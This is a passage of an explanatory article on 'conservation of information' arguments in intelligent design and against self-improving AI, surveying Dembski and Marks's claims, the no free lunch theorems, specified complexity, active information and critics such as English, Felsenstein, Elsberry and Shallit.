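# Conservation of information in intelligent design and in arguments against self-improving AI

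## What does "conservation of information" mean?

Since the 1980s, several authors have used the name "conservation of information" for the idea that a chain of reasoning, a computer program or a search cannot produce more information than went into it. The name now appears in two disputes, an older one about biology and a newer one about artificial intelligence (AI). In biology, advocates of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than unguided evolution does, argue that Darwinian evolution cannot create information and that the information in organisms must therefore have come from somewhere else. In AI, the claim is that a program that improves itself cannot exceed what its makers gave it, however many rounds of improvement it goes through.

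William Dembski, the mathematician and philosopher who did most to develop the first claim, has begun to apply the idea to machines. In a discussion of evolution and AI that Mind Matters (2025) reported, he describes someone hunting for an Easter egg while a helper calls out "warmer" and "colder". The clues help, but the helper has to know where the egg is, and Dembski argues that finding the right clues is at least as hard as finding the egg without them. This becomes an argument about evolution if natural selection replaces the helper, and an argument about self-improving AI if the replacement is the test a program uses to judge its own revisions. Whether either substitution works depends a good deal on what "search" and "information" mean, and not everyone in these disputes uses the words in the same way.

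### Searching, blindly and otherwise

A search space is the set of all candidates a search could return, such as all DNA sequences of a given length. The target is the subset that counts as success. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks use the example of a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered zero to nine. The search space has 100,000 combinations, and the target has one. Blind search picks candidates uniformly at random, without using feedback. Eight different tries at the lock have an 8 in 100,000 chance of success. The order of the tries doesn't change this, because a failed combination gives no hint about what to try next.

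In *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012), Dembski gives the biological example of searching all chains of 100 amino acids for ones that fold, and so might work as proteins. Citing mutation experiments, he estimates that at most one chain in 10^60 folds. If that estimate is even roughly right, a blind search has no realistic chance of finding one.

Biologists do not think evolution searches blindly, though, because organisms whose genes work better leave more offspring, and the next mutations arise in those offspring. They usually picture this with a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness value to every genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) and shows fitness as height. A landscape is smooth when similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness. On a smooth landscape, natural selection can reach much higher fitness through a series of small improvements.

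An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that imitates evolution. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them with a fitness function, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Richard Dawkins wrote a famous toy version for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It arrives at the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL because its fitness function gives higher scores to phrases that share more letters with that line. Dembski objects that Dawkins removed Shakespeare as the author of the phrase but still used Shakespeare's words to define the fitness function.

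Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements to AI systems make further improvements easier. For example, a model might write better training code for its successor, which is then better at writing training code for the next model. This process can also be described as a search in which the search space is the set of possible programs, the target is the programs more capable than the current one, and a test of capability serves as the measure of fitness. Organisms are tested by whether they survive and reproduce in a world they did not create, while a self-improving program's test may come from outside or from the program itself.

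### Four things called information

The most common measure of information in the evolution dispute is improbability. Dembski's *Intelligent Design as a Theory of Information* (1997) treats information as the realization of one possibility at the expense of others, and measures it as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of what happened. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 and so carry 3 bits. A royal flush, with a probability of about 0.000002, carries 19 bits, and two independent royal flushes carry 38, because the logarithm turns multiplied probabilities into added bits. The formula is standard, but using it requires a value for p, which depends on an assumption about how the event came about.

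Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, averaged this quantity over all possible outcomes to get the entropy H(X), the average uncertainty about X. From entropy comes mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the average uncertainty about X. In an example of Dembski's, Alice and Bob watch five tosses of a coin, but Alice misses the last toss and Bob misses the first. Alice's four tosses carry 4 bits of uncertainty. Bob's report leaves only the first toss unknown, which is 1 bit, so the two reports share 3 bits. Mutual information always relates two things and is the natural measure of how much one reveals about the other.

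Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and its definition doesn't involve probability. A very short program can output a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results.

In 2003, the biologist Jack Szostak proposed measuring information by usefulness. A sequence's functional information is −log₂ of the fraction of all sequences that do a given job at least as well as it does. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a recent attempt to extend the idea beyond living things and the objections to it, including that the value changes with context and that nobody can calculate it.

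These measures can give very different values for the same string. Suppose twenty coin tosses are recorded as 11001011101000110110. Fair tosses produce this string about once in a million attempts, so its improbability is 20 bits. The string 01010101010101010101 is equally improbable, but its Kolmogorov complexity is lower, because "write 01 ten times" describes it, while nothing much shorter than the string itself seems to describe the first. (With strings this short the gap is small and depends on the programming language, but with a million digits it is unmistakable.) The first string therefore has about as much information as twenty digits can have on either measure, but it has no use. If someone then sets a lock with twenty two-way switches to match it, it becomes the only one of about a million possible strings that opens the lock. It then has 20 bits of functional information, although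 its digits haven't changed.

Proving that a process cannot increase one of these quantities therefore doesn't prove that it cannot increase the others. Coin tossing easily generates improbable, incompressible strings, but both disputes are about something closer to function. Dembski's *Nature's Missing Law of Information* compares two compact discs, one holding radio noise and the other a Beethoven symphony. The noise would probably need a longer program to generate it, yet the symphony has the kind of order Dembski wants to explain. He calls this specified complexity, meaning a pattern that is both very improbable under chance and independently describable. Talk.Origins Archive's *Information Theory and Creationism* (2005), a critic's page, describes this as quite different from Shannon's information.

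### The phrase before intelligent design

The immunologist Peter Medawar wrote of a "Law of Conservation of Information" in *The Limits of Science* (1984). Under this law, quoted in LearnTheBible's *Law of Conservation of Information*, neither logical deduction nor any other "mere act of mind or computer-programmable operation" can yield more information than was in the axioms, other premises or reports of observations it started from. Information here means logical content, which deduction makes explicit.

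According to *Minor Insight from a Major Figure*, William Havender's review of the book in Reason, Medawar used the law to show that science cannot answer questions such as how everything began or what the point of living is. He was not writing about evolution. Havender makes the good objection that the law sets no limit on the conclusions until somebody establishes what the premises contain, and that scientific findings might already contain clues to these questions. Medawar's list of starting material also includes reports of observations, so the law allows a reasoner to acquire new premises by observing something new.

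Ten years later, a different kind of conservation law appeared in machine learning. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Suppose a learner has to predict yes or no for a case it has never seen. If every possible pattern of answers counts equally, the answer for the new case is yes in half the patterns consistent with the learner's experience and no in the other half, so any prediction rule is right half the time. Schaffer's law concerns performance and is not stated in terms of information. One reply, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the law but argued that adding up performance this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

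David Wolpert and William Macready circulated a similar result for search in 1995 and published it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They proved that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, each weighted equally, which is known as the no free lunch theorem. In an online discussion of the 1995 version, the researcher Bill Spears called this conservation of performance. Tom English, a computer scientist, thought conservation of information might explain it.

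### English's lemma and English's retraction

English (1996), in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, considers an unknown function F that assigns a value to every point in a search space. An optimizer visits points one at a time, never the same one twice, and may use the values it has seen to choose where to go next. English's "Conservation Lemma" is

pₓ(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(F(x₁) = y₁, …, F(xₙ) = yₙ)

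The left side is the probability that a run through the points x₁ to xₙ yields the values y₁ to yₙ, and the right side is the probability that those points had those values anyway. Looking at values does not change how they are distributed. If the points are like identical roulette wheels, as in English's comparison, the order in which anyone visits them makes no difference.

The paper also gives an example in which opening a box provides information about the others but doesn't help the searcher choose which to open next. One of four boxes, chosen at random, contains a prize. Each box on its own carries about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, or 3.24 bits for the four, while the arrangement as a whole carries only 2 bits, so the boxes share about 1.24 bits of mutual information. Opening an empty box raises the odds for the remaining three equally, so no order of opening is better than any other.

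English concluded in 1996 that an optimizer's success must come from prior information about the kind of problem it faces. At the end of the same paper, English wrote that the lemma "clearly does not apply" to natural evolution, because organisms are part of the ecosystems they adapt to and their evolution changes the fitness function.

Design advocates took up the first conclusion. Dembski and Marks listed "English's Law of Conservation of Information" among the forerunners of their own work, and Dembski, writing in Evolution News & Views, cited English alongside Medawar for the view that information is only ever redistributed. English disowned this in *A note to reviewers of papers by Dembski and Marks* (2012), writing that Dembski and Marks had made up the law's name. English also regretted having called the lemma a conservation lemma, and urged reviewers to insist on a rigorous definition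 of "search". A reissue of the 1996 paper has corrections in brackets and an added preface by English headed "Sampling Bias Is Not Information".

The correction keeps the mathematics but withdraws the interpretation. English now holds that the lemma shows the choice of points to be statistically independent of the values found there, so the optimizer has no information about the values it has not seen. One optimizer beats another on a given problem because its bias suits that problem better. The original paper had said that hammers contain information about driving nails. On the corrected view, a toolmaker who knows about nails gives the hammer its form, but the hammer itself has never registered a signal about anything. English (2014) is blunter in *Response to Denyse O’Leary at Salvo*, telling a journalist who had cited the 1996 paper, "It is absurd to speak of conserving what does not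 exist."

The disagreement is still about more than words. English and Dembski agree that a programmer who understands a problem can shape an algorithm to fit it, but they disagree about a good fit that no programmer arranged. English sees such a fit as a bias that suits the problem, and says the lemma doesn't require an informed party to have supplied it. Dembski argues that the fit is itself improbable and must be accounted for.

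### What each side set out to show

Dembski and Marks turned this idea into a law about search. Their measure, active information, is the logarithm of the ratio of a search's chance of success to that of a blind search. According to the abstract of their paper "Life's Conservation Law", which English reprints, raising the chance of success from p to q requires at least log(q/p) of information, because the better search must itself be found. A treasure map makes the treasure easy to find, but for every spot on the island there is a possible map that marks it, so someone who picks a map at random is no more likely to find the treasure than someone who digs at random. This is the displacement argument, the claim that explaining a successful search by something that helped it only moves the improbability to the origin of that help.

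In a passage reproduced in the blog post *No Evo Challenge from Dembski*, they dispute that evolution can create information from scratch, and they infer that it is "inherently teleological", meaning directed toward ends. They say they are not disputing common descent or gradual evolution, or even that natural selection may be the main mechanism of evolution. Dembski's 1997 paper went further and attributed the origin of information to intelligent causes. Dembski now likens the law to the second law of thermodynamics, as a statement of what nature cannot do.

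The critics are mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and biologists. The Panda's Thumb's *Conservation of arguments* (2025), a post on a blog that defends evolutionary biology, names Richard Wein, Jason Rosenhouse, Mark Perakh, Wesley Elsberry, Jeffrey Shallit, Erik Tellgren and Ole Häggström among those who answered Dembski's earlier argument from no free lunch. The post presents Dembski's argument as an old one that these critics and others have already answered. Most of the post concerns fitness landscapes, and it argues that real ones are far smoother than a landscape picked at random from all the possible ones would be. It also argues, more briefly, that the law does not rule out natural selection, even taken at face value. If the information was already in the shape of the fitness landscape, selection can still bring it into the genome, which is what biologists wanted to explain.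 The post also questions whether Dembski and Marks concede as much as they appear to, since they have always been reluctant to credit selection with much.

An earlier version of the claim about self-improving programs appears in Dembski's 1997 paper, but only to illustrate a formula. Let A be a computer program and B its output. If the program is deterministic, the probability of B given A is 1, so B adds −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information to A. Dembski compares this to a second copy of *Hamlet*, which adds nothing to the first. The calculation applies to a program that uses no randomness and receives no outside input while it runs.

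## Does specified complexity obey a conservation law?

Dembski's first conservation law, which predates his work with Marks on search, concerns specified complexity. In 1997 he wrote that natural causes can transmit specified complexity but never originate it, and in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002) he offered a proof. If the law held, finding specified complexity in an organism would show that something other than natural causes had put it there, whatever biologists later discovered about the organism's ancestry.

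### Painting the target first

Dembski explains specification with an archer shooting at a large wall. Wherever the arrow lands, that exact spot was very improbable, but the shot is evidence of skill only if it hits a target painted beforehand. He calls a target painted around the arrow afterwards a fabrication. But people can recognise a genuine pattern after the event if they could have formed it without seeing the outcome. Suppose six children each bring their parents an anniversary present, and the presents form a matching set of china. The parents weren't expecting china, but they know what a matching set is, so they can infer that the children planned it.

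In "specified complexity," "complex" means improbable. In the 2002 version, a function g scores every possible outcome, and the target T contains all outcomes that score at or above a chosen value. The amount of specified information is −log₂ P(T). Dembski's standard example is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who drew lots for the top line of the ballot and put his own party, the Democrats, first 40 times out of 41. Every sequence of 41 fair draws is equally improbable, so the calculation has to include every sequence that puts the Democrats first at least 40 times. There are 42 of them, which gives a probability of 42 × 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 50 billion (roughly 36 bits).

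Improbable things happen somewhere in a large universe, so Dembski sets a threshold that is supposed to allow for this. According to Richard Wein's critique on TalkOrigins (2002), Dembski multiplies 10^80 elementary particles by 10^45 changes of state per second and by 10^25 seconds to get 10^150 opportunities. A specified event with a probability below 1 in 10^150, or about 500 bits, has specified complexity. Dembski allows looser thresholds for cases like Caputo's.

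One way to use this measure is to list the natural explanations for something, find that each makes it too improbable, and conclude that it was designed. Wein calls this an argument from ignorance, because it accepts design by default without asking how plausible design is. Archaeologists do consider plausibility. They would call a doubtful flint an arrowhead much more readily if it came from a prehistoric settlement than if it came from Antarctica, because they know something about who made arrowheads and where. Elimination also misled Kepler, who thought the moon's craters were too circular to be accidental and attributed them to the moon's inhabitants.

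Dembski's only biological calculation of this kind is for the flagellum, the whip-like tail that *E. coli* swims with. Part of it puts the probability of collecting suitable proteins in 250 random draws from the bacterium's 4,289 kinds of protein at (500/4289)^250. This figure rules out only a process that no biologist thinks produced flagella. A conservation law would avoid this difficulty because it would rule out every natural process, including those nobody has thought of.

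### Carrying the specification backwards

Dembski divides natural causes into chance, necessity and mixtures of the two. Chance can produce a long random string, which is complex but unspecified, or a short word, which is specified but not complex. It is too unlikely to produce something that is both specified and complex past the threshold. Necessity adds no specified complexity, by the same calculation he applied to computer programs. He argues that any mixture can be described as a chance step followed by a deterministic one, and that neither step generates specified complexity.

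*No Free Lunch* has a more careful proof for the deterministic step, which Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, examine in detail. Let f be a function that turns inputs into outputs, and suppose that an output has specified complexity because it falls in a target T₁, the set of outputs to which g gives a score of at least γ. Dembski now needs a target for the inputs. He gets one by scoring each input according to the output it leads to:

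T₀ = {x : g(f(x)) ≥ γ}

An input lies in T₀ exactly when f sends it into T₁. The probability that f produces an output in T₁ therefore equals the probability that the input is in T₀, so the two targets have the same number of bits. Dembski concludes that the input already had all the specified complexity of the output.

He then acknowledges that the function might itself add information, so he counts f as part of the input. Elsberry and Shallit object that he never explains how to measure the information in f. The natural way, given his other remarks, is to treat f as a random choice from all possible functions. For the fitness function in Dawkins's weasel program, which gives each 28-character string a score from 0 to 28, this gives about 5.8 × 10^40 bits, although a few dozen characters of computer code can describe the same function.

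### A scrambled flower

In *Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (National Center for Science Education, 2007), the biologist Joe Felsenstein tests the proof on a black-and-white picture of a zinnia, 101 pixels by 100. There are about 10^3040 possible pictures of that size. Felsenstein supposes that at most 10^100 of them look as much like a flower as this one, so a random picture has a probability below 10^−2940 of doing so. That corresponds to more than 9,700 bits, nearly twenty times Dembski's threshold.

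Felsenstein then shuffles the pixels. The new picture has the same 3,511 black pixels but looks like static. Because a computer generated the shuffle in a repeatable way, there is a reverse shuffle, G, that restores the flower. G is a deterministic function that turns a picture with no resemblance to a flower into one with 9,700 bits of specified complexity, which the law is supposed to forbid.

The proof avoids the problem by giving the shuffled picture a different specification, "like a flower once G has rearranged it". Exactly as many pictures fit this description as fit "like a flower", so the number of bits stays the same. But biologists want to know how genomes come to meet a fixed specification, coding for a highly fit organism. A genome that would become fit only after a long series of changes isn't fit now, yet under the proof it already has as many bits of specified complexity as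 its remote descendants. To rule out natural selection, Dembski would need to show that a population can't reach the highly fit genomes unless it starts among them, and his proof doesn't address this.

A defender could reply that G works only because somebody recorded how the flower was shuffled. That is a fair point about where G came from, but it is the displacement argument, and a defender who makes it concedes that a function can raise specified complexity under a fixed specification.

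The published reply, *Information, Past and Present* (Ewert 2013), makes a different argument. Winston Ewert, who works with Dembski and Marks, wrote it for an intelligent design website. He agrees that the proof uses two specifications but asks why this should matter. He writes that the law was never an argument that no process can raise the probability of high-fitness genomes; it "takes the improbability as a premise". If selection is unlikely to produce an adaptation, then selection doesn't explain it. Few biologists would dispute that, but the improbability must then be shown by other means. Ewert's account is also hard to reconcile with the 1997 paper, in which Dembski says that natural causes are incapable "in principle" of explaining specified complexity.

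Elsberry and Shallit found a different fault in the same step. Under Dembski's own rules, an observer must be able to form the pattern from background knowledge, but the carried-back pattern includes f, which the observer may know nothing about. If a machine decrypts messages in some unknown way and prints a thousand characters of English, the observer recognises the English as specified but sees only gibberish in the input, so to the observer the machine appears to have created specified complexity. Ewert answers that the method was meant only to avoid false positives, and that an observer who investigated the machine would learn f and could then recognise the input as specified too. This answer works for the machine, but it limits a law about all functions to those the observer understands, as Elsberry and Shallit had already pointed out. For a living thing, f would have to include billions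 of years of history.

Dembski's mixed process also has only one chance step and one deterministic step, whereas evolution alternates mutation and selection over many generations. In Felsenstein's example, a quarter of the population has each of the four DNA letters at one position in a gene, and those with C have 10% higher fitness than the rest. After 84 generations, 99.9% of the copies have C. Uncertainty about the letter has fallen by almost 2 bits, and the population is fitter by the same standard. About 250 such positions would be enough to reach Dembski's 500-bit threshold if their effects on fitness were independent.

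Dembski denies that specified complexity can build up bit by bit. He calls it holistic, arguing that METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL has more of it than the same six words without their order. Wein replies that this may be true of sentences but does not limit what a process can accumulate when selection keeps each small gain.

Dembski does accept that bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics by Darwinian means, which Felsenstein considers fatal to the law. That is too quick for the 2002 version, which Wein writes as

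I(Y & X) ≤ I(Y) + 500

where Y is a set of causes and X is what they produce. Gains of up to 500 bits are allowed, and resistance that takes a few mutations would presumably fit within that. (As Wein notes, a rule that permits gains is hardly a conservation law.) But Dembski gives no good reason why a population that has gained a few dozen bits this way couldn't later gain a few dozen more.

### Which probability?

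These calculations all need a value for p, and Elsberry and Shallit show that Dembski obtains it in two incompatible ways. In one passage of *No Free Lunch*, he reasons that because Dawkins's weasel program reaches its target phrase every time, the phrase has probability 1 and no complexity. A few pages later, he treats all 28-character strings as equally likely, which gives the same phrase a probability of about 1 in 10^40. He then says the phrase has specified complexity, though he admits he is applying the threshold loosely.

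If all strings count as equally likely, specified complexity is easy to produce. In one of Elsberry and Shallit's examples, a program starts with an empty string and repeatedly tosses a coin, adding a 0 to both ends or a 1 to both ends. The tosses 1, 0, 1 give 11, then 0110, then 101101. After n tosses the string is a palindrome of 2n digits. Only 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ strings of that length are palindromes, so the string has n bits of specified information, and 500 tosses reach Dembski's threshold. A more elaborate program finds a shortest round trip through a square grid of cities, choosing at random among the many routes that tie. Elsberry and Shallit's formula gives roughly 2,400 bits for a 20-by-20 grid. The only input is the grid's size, which takes a few bits, and the program's length doesn't depend on that size.

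On this reading, nature would be full of specified complexity. The symmetry of ice crystals would qualify, and Wein adds that the orbits of the planets would too. Dembski answers that ice crystals have to take those shapes, given the properties of water. That is sensible, but it uses the probability of the shapes given their actual cause. By that standard, an organism that natural selection was likely to produce wouldn't have specified complexity either.

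Wein finds the same switch in Dembski's justification of the law. Dembski's example of a signal from intelligent aliens, taken from the film *Contact*, is a sequence of 1,126 beats and pauses that lists the prime numbers up to 101. A short program can print this sequence, and because it prints the same thing every time, the output has probability 1 and adds 0 bits. Dembski uses this reasoning to argue that deterministic processes create no information. But when the same sequence arrives from space, he treats each beat and pause as a coin toss, which gives 1,126 bits.

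Ewert bases the probability on the actual causes, writing that the design inference has always required the probability under every relevant hypothesis, including natural selection. This position is consistent, even if some passages in *No Free Lunch* aren't. But it means that nobody can say whether an organism has specified complexity until they know how likely natural selection was to produce it, which is what they hoped to learn from the measure. Felsenstein, in *Does CSI enable us to detect Design?* (2013), makes this objection to Dembski's revised definition of 2005, which explicitly includes selection among the chance hypotheses and changes the threshold to 1 in 10^120.

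### The second law of thermodynamics

In *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, the physicist Sean Devine (2014) examines what the law would become with a better measure. He replaces Dembski's quantity with the "deficiency in randomness", the length of a string minus its Kolmogorov complexity. A typical record of 200 coin tosses needs about 200 bits to describe. A record of 200 heads needs little more than the 8 bits it takes to write the number 200, so its deficiency is about 192. Because short programs are scarce, fewer than one string in 2^m can be compressed by more than m bits. The deficiency therefore works as a test for chance without anyone having to choose a pattern.

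With suitable coding, the length of the shortest description of a physical system behaves like its entropy. The system's order is how much shorter that description is than the one for a fully disordered system. If order in this sense can never increase, entropy can never decrease, which is the second law of thermodynamics. That law applies to closed systems, and the Earth isn't one, because sunlight comes in and heat goes out. Devine's example of order increasing in a system that isn't closed is lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock. Below a certain temperature, the magnetic directions of its iron atoms line up as the rock gives off heat. Getting this alignment by chance alone would be like tossing a coin for every atom and getting heads each time.

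Devine's version is true, but it is less clear whether it is still about biology, because something can be orderly without having a function, as a magnetised rock is. Genomes do have functions, yet Elsberry and Shallit report that researchers have managed to compress DNA very little, which suggests that genomes have little order of this kind. An energy supply also doesn't explain any particular adaptation. It only means that thermodynamics doesn't forbid one.

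### Algorithmic specified complexity

Design advocates have also turned to Kolmogorov complexity. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2014), in *Algorithmic Specified Complexity*, define

A(x, C, p) = −log₂ p(x) − K(x | C)

Here p is a chance hypothesis, C is some background knowledge (the "context"), and K(x | C) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x when the program has access to C. A high score means that x is improbable under p but easy to describe given C. The measure includes context because some patterns, such as English prose, aren't simple and compress well only with the help of something like a dictionary. Dembski and Ewert use the same kind of measure, improbability minus description length, in the second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023).

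The score depends heavily on p. Ewert and colleagues take the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", stored as 1,376 bits, with the alphabet as context. If the hypothesis is that a coin toss determined each bit, the score is about 1,160 bits, ignoring a constant for the length of the decoding program. If the hypothesis is that somebody picked letters and spaces at random, the score is about −11. Adding the *Oxford English Dictionary* to the context raises this second score to 25, but a hypothesis that somebody picked words at random would again explain all of the specification.

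A sound theorem underlies the measure. If x is drawn from p, the probability that it scores α bits or more is at most 2^−α. The proof is short. A score that high means that p(x) is at most 2^−α × 2^−K(x|C). The factors 2^−K(x|C) sum to at most 1 over all strings, a standard fact about programs that mark their own end, so the high-scoring strings together have probability at most 2^−α. Tom English reworked the original proof in *Proving a theorem of Ewert, Marks, and Dembski* (2014) and later added that the theorem follows from a very simple result in probability.

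The theorem bounds scores only if x really does come from p. A high score is therefore a reason to reject p, but it doesn't show what produced x instead. Ewert and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time. Tested against a fair coin, the sequence scores about 62 bits. (They report 343 because they calculated the coin's entropy with natural logarithms.) Tested against the biased coin that produced it, the sequence scores −20. The high score was evidence that the coin was biased, but no designer chose the sequence.

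A high score therefore counts against evolution only if p is the probability that evolution produces x. Eric Holloway, who defends the measure, accepted something close to this on the forum Peaceful Science. He wrote that a high score indicates something beyond chance and necessity if p properly covers all such causes. Nobody has a value of p that does this for an organism.

In *Is Algorithmic Specified Complexity Useless for Analyzing Evolution?* (Panda's Thumb, 2019), Felsenstein objects that the arguments about this measure don't model selection. They apply a function, possibly a random one, to a single genome. This might represent mutation, but selection requires a population whose members differ in fitness. Felsenstein also doubts that the measure tracks anything selection favours. Simpler descriptions raise the score, but fitter organisms have no known tendency to be easier to describe.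 It is also unclear whether the description should be of the genome or the body.

Whether algorithmic specified complexity is conserved is a separate dispute. Holloway and a co-author published a proof that it is, and English answered with counterexamples and a list of errors. Also in support of conservation, Mind Matters' *Does information theory support design in nature?* (2018) cites Leonid Levin's result that no mixture of random and deterministic processing can increase the mutual information between independently specified strings. Holloway notes that algorithmic specified complexity is a form of mutual information for one particular choice of p, which connects it to Levin's result. But a genome under selection isn't independent of its environment, since the environment affects which genomes get copied.

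Dembski has mostly answered his critics by pointing to later work. In 2013 he wrote that the objections of Felsenstein, Shallit and others "don't hold water", but, as Felsenstein complained, he didn't defend the proof against either of the faults they had found. He said instead that his work with Marks had "reconceptualized and significantly expanded" the argument. The notes to *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), an interview with him on the podcast ID the Future, now list specified complexity and the law of conservation of information as two separate pillars of intelligent design. The newer version of the law is about how likely a search is to succeed, and its theorems don't rely on the 2002 proof.

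## What do the theorems about search prove?

The newer law of conservation of information builds on Wolpert and Macready's no free lunch theorem. Dembski and Marks added a measure of success in bits and a theorem about choosing a search from a collection. Most of the mathematics is short, and examples with three points or sixteen squares are enough to check nearly all of it.

### Eight functions on three points

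Suppose three points in a row each have a value of 0 or 1, and an algorithm searches them for a 1. Eight possible functions assign values to the points: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The algorithm checks one point and may use its value to decide which point to check next.

Wherever the algorithm looks first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. Wherever it looks next, two of the other four have a 1. Two queries therefore find a 1 in 4 + 2 = 6 of the functions, whatever rule the algorithm follows. Seeing a 0 at the left end doesn't help it choose where to look next, because among the functions that start with 0, a 1 is as common in the middle as at the right.

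Wolpert and Macready prove the same thing for any finite search space and any finite set of values. Let a be an algorithm, f a function, and y a sequence of values that m queries might return. Then the sum over all functions

Σ P(y | f, m, a)

is the same for every a. Since this holds for each possible sequence y, it also holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the values found, such as the best value so far. It holds for algorithms that make random choices too. One might expect an algorithm that climbs towards higher values to find high values more often than one that always moves downhill, but averaged over all functions it doesn't.

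In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the theorem "correct but banal" and gives a simple reason why it holds. Picking a function at random, with every function equally likely, amounts to drawing the value at each point independently. In the same way, giving all 36 results of two dice equal probability amounts to rolling two fair dice that don't affect each other. The function values already seen therefore don't help predict the rest, as English's roulette wheels also illustrate.

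The theorem counts only distinct queries. An algorithm that looks at the left end twice finds a 1 in four of the eight functions instead of six, so algorithms that repeat queries are worse on average. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) makes this point about practical algorithms, many of which revisit points. The theorem also doesn't cover running time, or methods that use more than the values at the points they visit. Wolpert and Macready show that even when two algorithms have equal averages, one can beat the other by a lot on some function without ever losing by a lot, provided it loses by a little on many others.

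If n of the N points in a space are targets, and all placements of the targets are equally likely, a search that never checks the same point twice needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) queries on average to reach its first target. For the combination lock, with 100,000 settings and one target, the average is 50,000.5 tries.

### When one algorithm is better than another

Now suppose the values never decrease from left to right, which leaves only four functions, 000, 001, 011 and 111. Querying the right end first finds a 1 in three of the four, compared with two for the middle and one for the left end. The first value now also gives information about the others. For example, if the right end has a 0, so do the other two points.

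The four excluded functions are 010, 100, 101 and 110. On these, starting at the right succeeds once and starting at the left succeeds three times, exactly reversing the advantage on the other four. Each starting point succeeds on four of the eight functions, but not on the same four. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric description, an algorithm's performance measures how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it meets. In this small case, its performance is the sum of the probabilities of the functions on which it succeeds.

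The theorem also holds for some smaller classes of functions. A class is closed under permutation if rearranging a function's values among the points always gives a function in the class. The class 001, 010 and 100 is closed, and any first query finds the 1 in one function out of three. The class of non-decreasing functions isn't closed, since swapping the first and last values of 001 gives 100. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that when every function in a class is equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally well if and only if the class is closed under permutation.

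Few classes of functions meet this condition. Igel and Toussaint derive a formula for the number that do in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 possible classes meet it. With eight points and two values, the share is about 4 in 10^75.

These counts alone don't settle much, because the problems people want to solve aren't a random selection of functions. Igel and Toussaint therefore also look at restrictions that real problems tend to satisfy, such as a limit on steepness. Suppose some pairs of points are neighbours and others aren't, and take the function in the class with the widest gap between its highest and lowest values. If no function in the class changes by that much between neighbouring points, the class can't be closed, because some rearrangement of the first function's values would put its highest next to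 its lowest. A limit on the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) also prevents the class from being closed if it is below the largest number that rearranging the values could produce.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* extends the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms perform equally well exactly when any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. In the three-point example, the functions 001, 010 and 100 would need equal probabilities, and so would 011, 101 and 110, but the first group could be much more likely than the second. When the condition fails, some algorithms do better than others. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on small instances of permutation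 problems, which include route planning and scheduling.

Knowing that the condition fails isn't enough to tell which algorithm is better. Someone who knows that the values run in order, but not in which direction, has no reason to start at one end rather than the other. Wolpert and Macready stress that a problem's structure justifies choosing an algorithm only if the person choosing knows the structure and picks accordingly. That knowledge affects whether the choice is justified, but not how well the algorithm performs. On non-decreasing functions, an algorithm that starts at the right succeeds in three cases out of four, whether or not anybody chose it for that reason.

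### Measuring success in bits

Dembski and Marks turn chances of success into amounts of information with three definitions. Let p be the probability that blind search succeeds and q the probability that some other search succeeds. Then

- endogenous information is −log₂ p, the difficulty of the problem for blind search
- exogenous information is −log₂ q, the difficulty that remains for the other search
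- active information is log₂(q/p), the difference between the two

*Conservation of Information in Search* applies these to eight tries at the combination lock. For a blind search, p is 8 in 100,000, or 13.6 bits. A tip that every digit is even leaves only 3,125 combinations, so q is 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. The active information is 5 bits, because the search space is 32 times smaller. If the tip is wrong and every digit is odd, q is zero and the active information is minus infinity.

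Active information is zero when a search does as well as blind search, and it reaches its maximum, the endogenous information, when success is certain. Erik Tellgren, in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, points out that all three quantities called "information" are success probabilities, or a ratio of them, on a logarithmic scale. The name doesn't make the mathematics wrong, but the definitions don't measure what anyone knows, and a search can have active information for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

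For example, *Conservation of Information in Search* assigns about log₂ Q bits of active information to Q blind guesses when the baseline is one guess, so 1,024 guesses have about 10 bits. English objects in *Work is not information* (2009) that guessing a DNA sequence a thousand times by rolling a four-sided die takes more work than guessing it once but uses no more knowledge about the problem. The objection is sound. Comparing searches that make the same number of queries, as in the lock example, avoids the problem, and Dembski had already set up the comparison this way in *The Conservation of Information* (2006).

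### The weasel phrase

METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each can be any of 27 symbols. A blind guess at the whole phrase succeeds with probability 27⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40, so the endogenous information is

28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits

Dembski and Marks compare this with what they call partitioned search. After each guess, the search keeps every letter that is in the right place and guesses the others again. The chance of having the whole phrase after Q guesses is

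q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸

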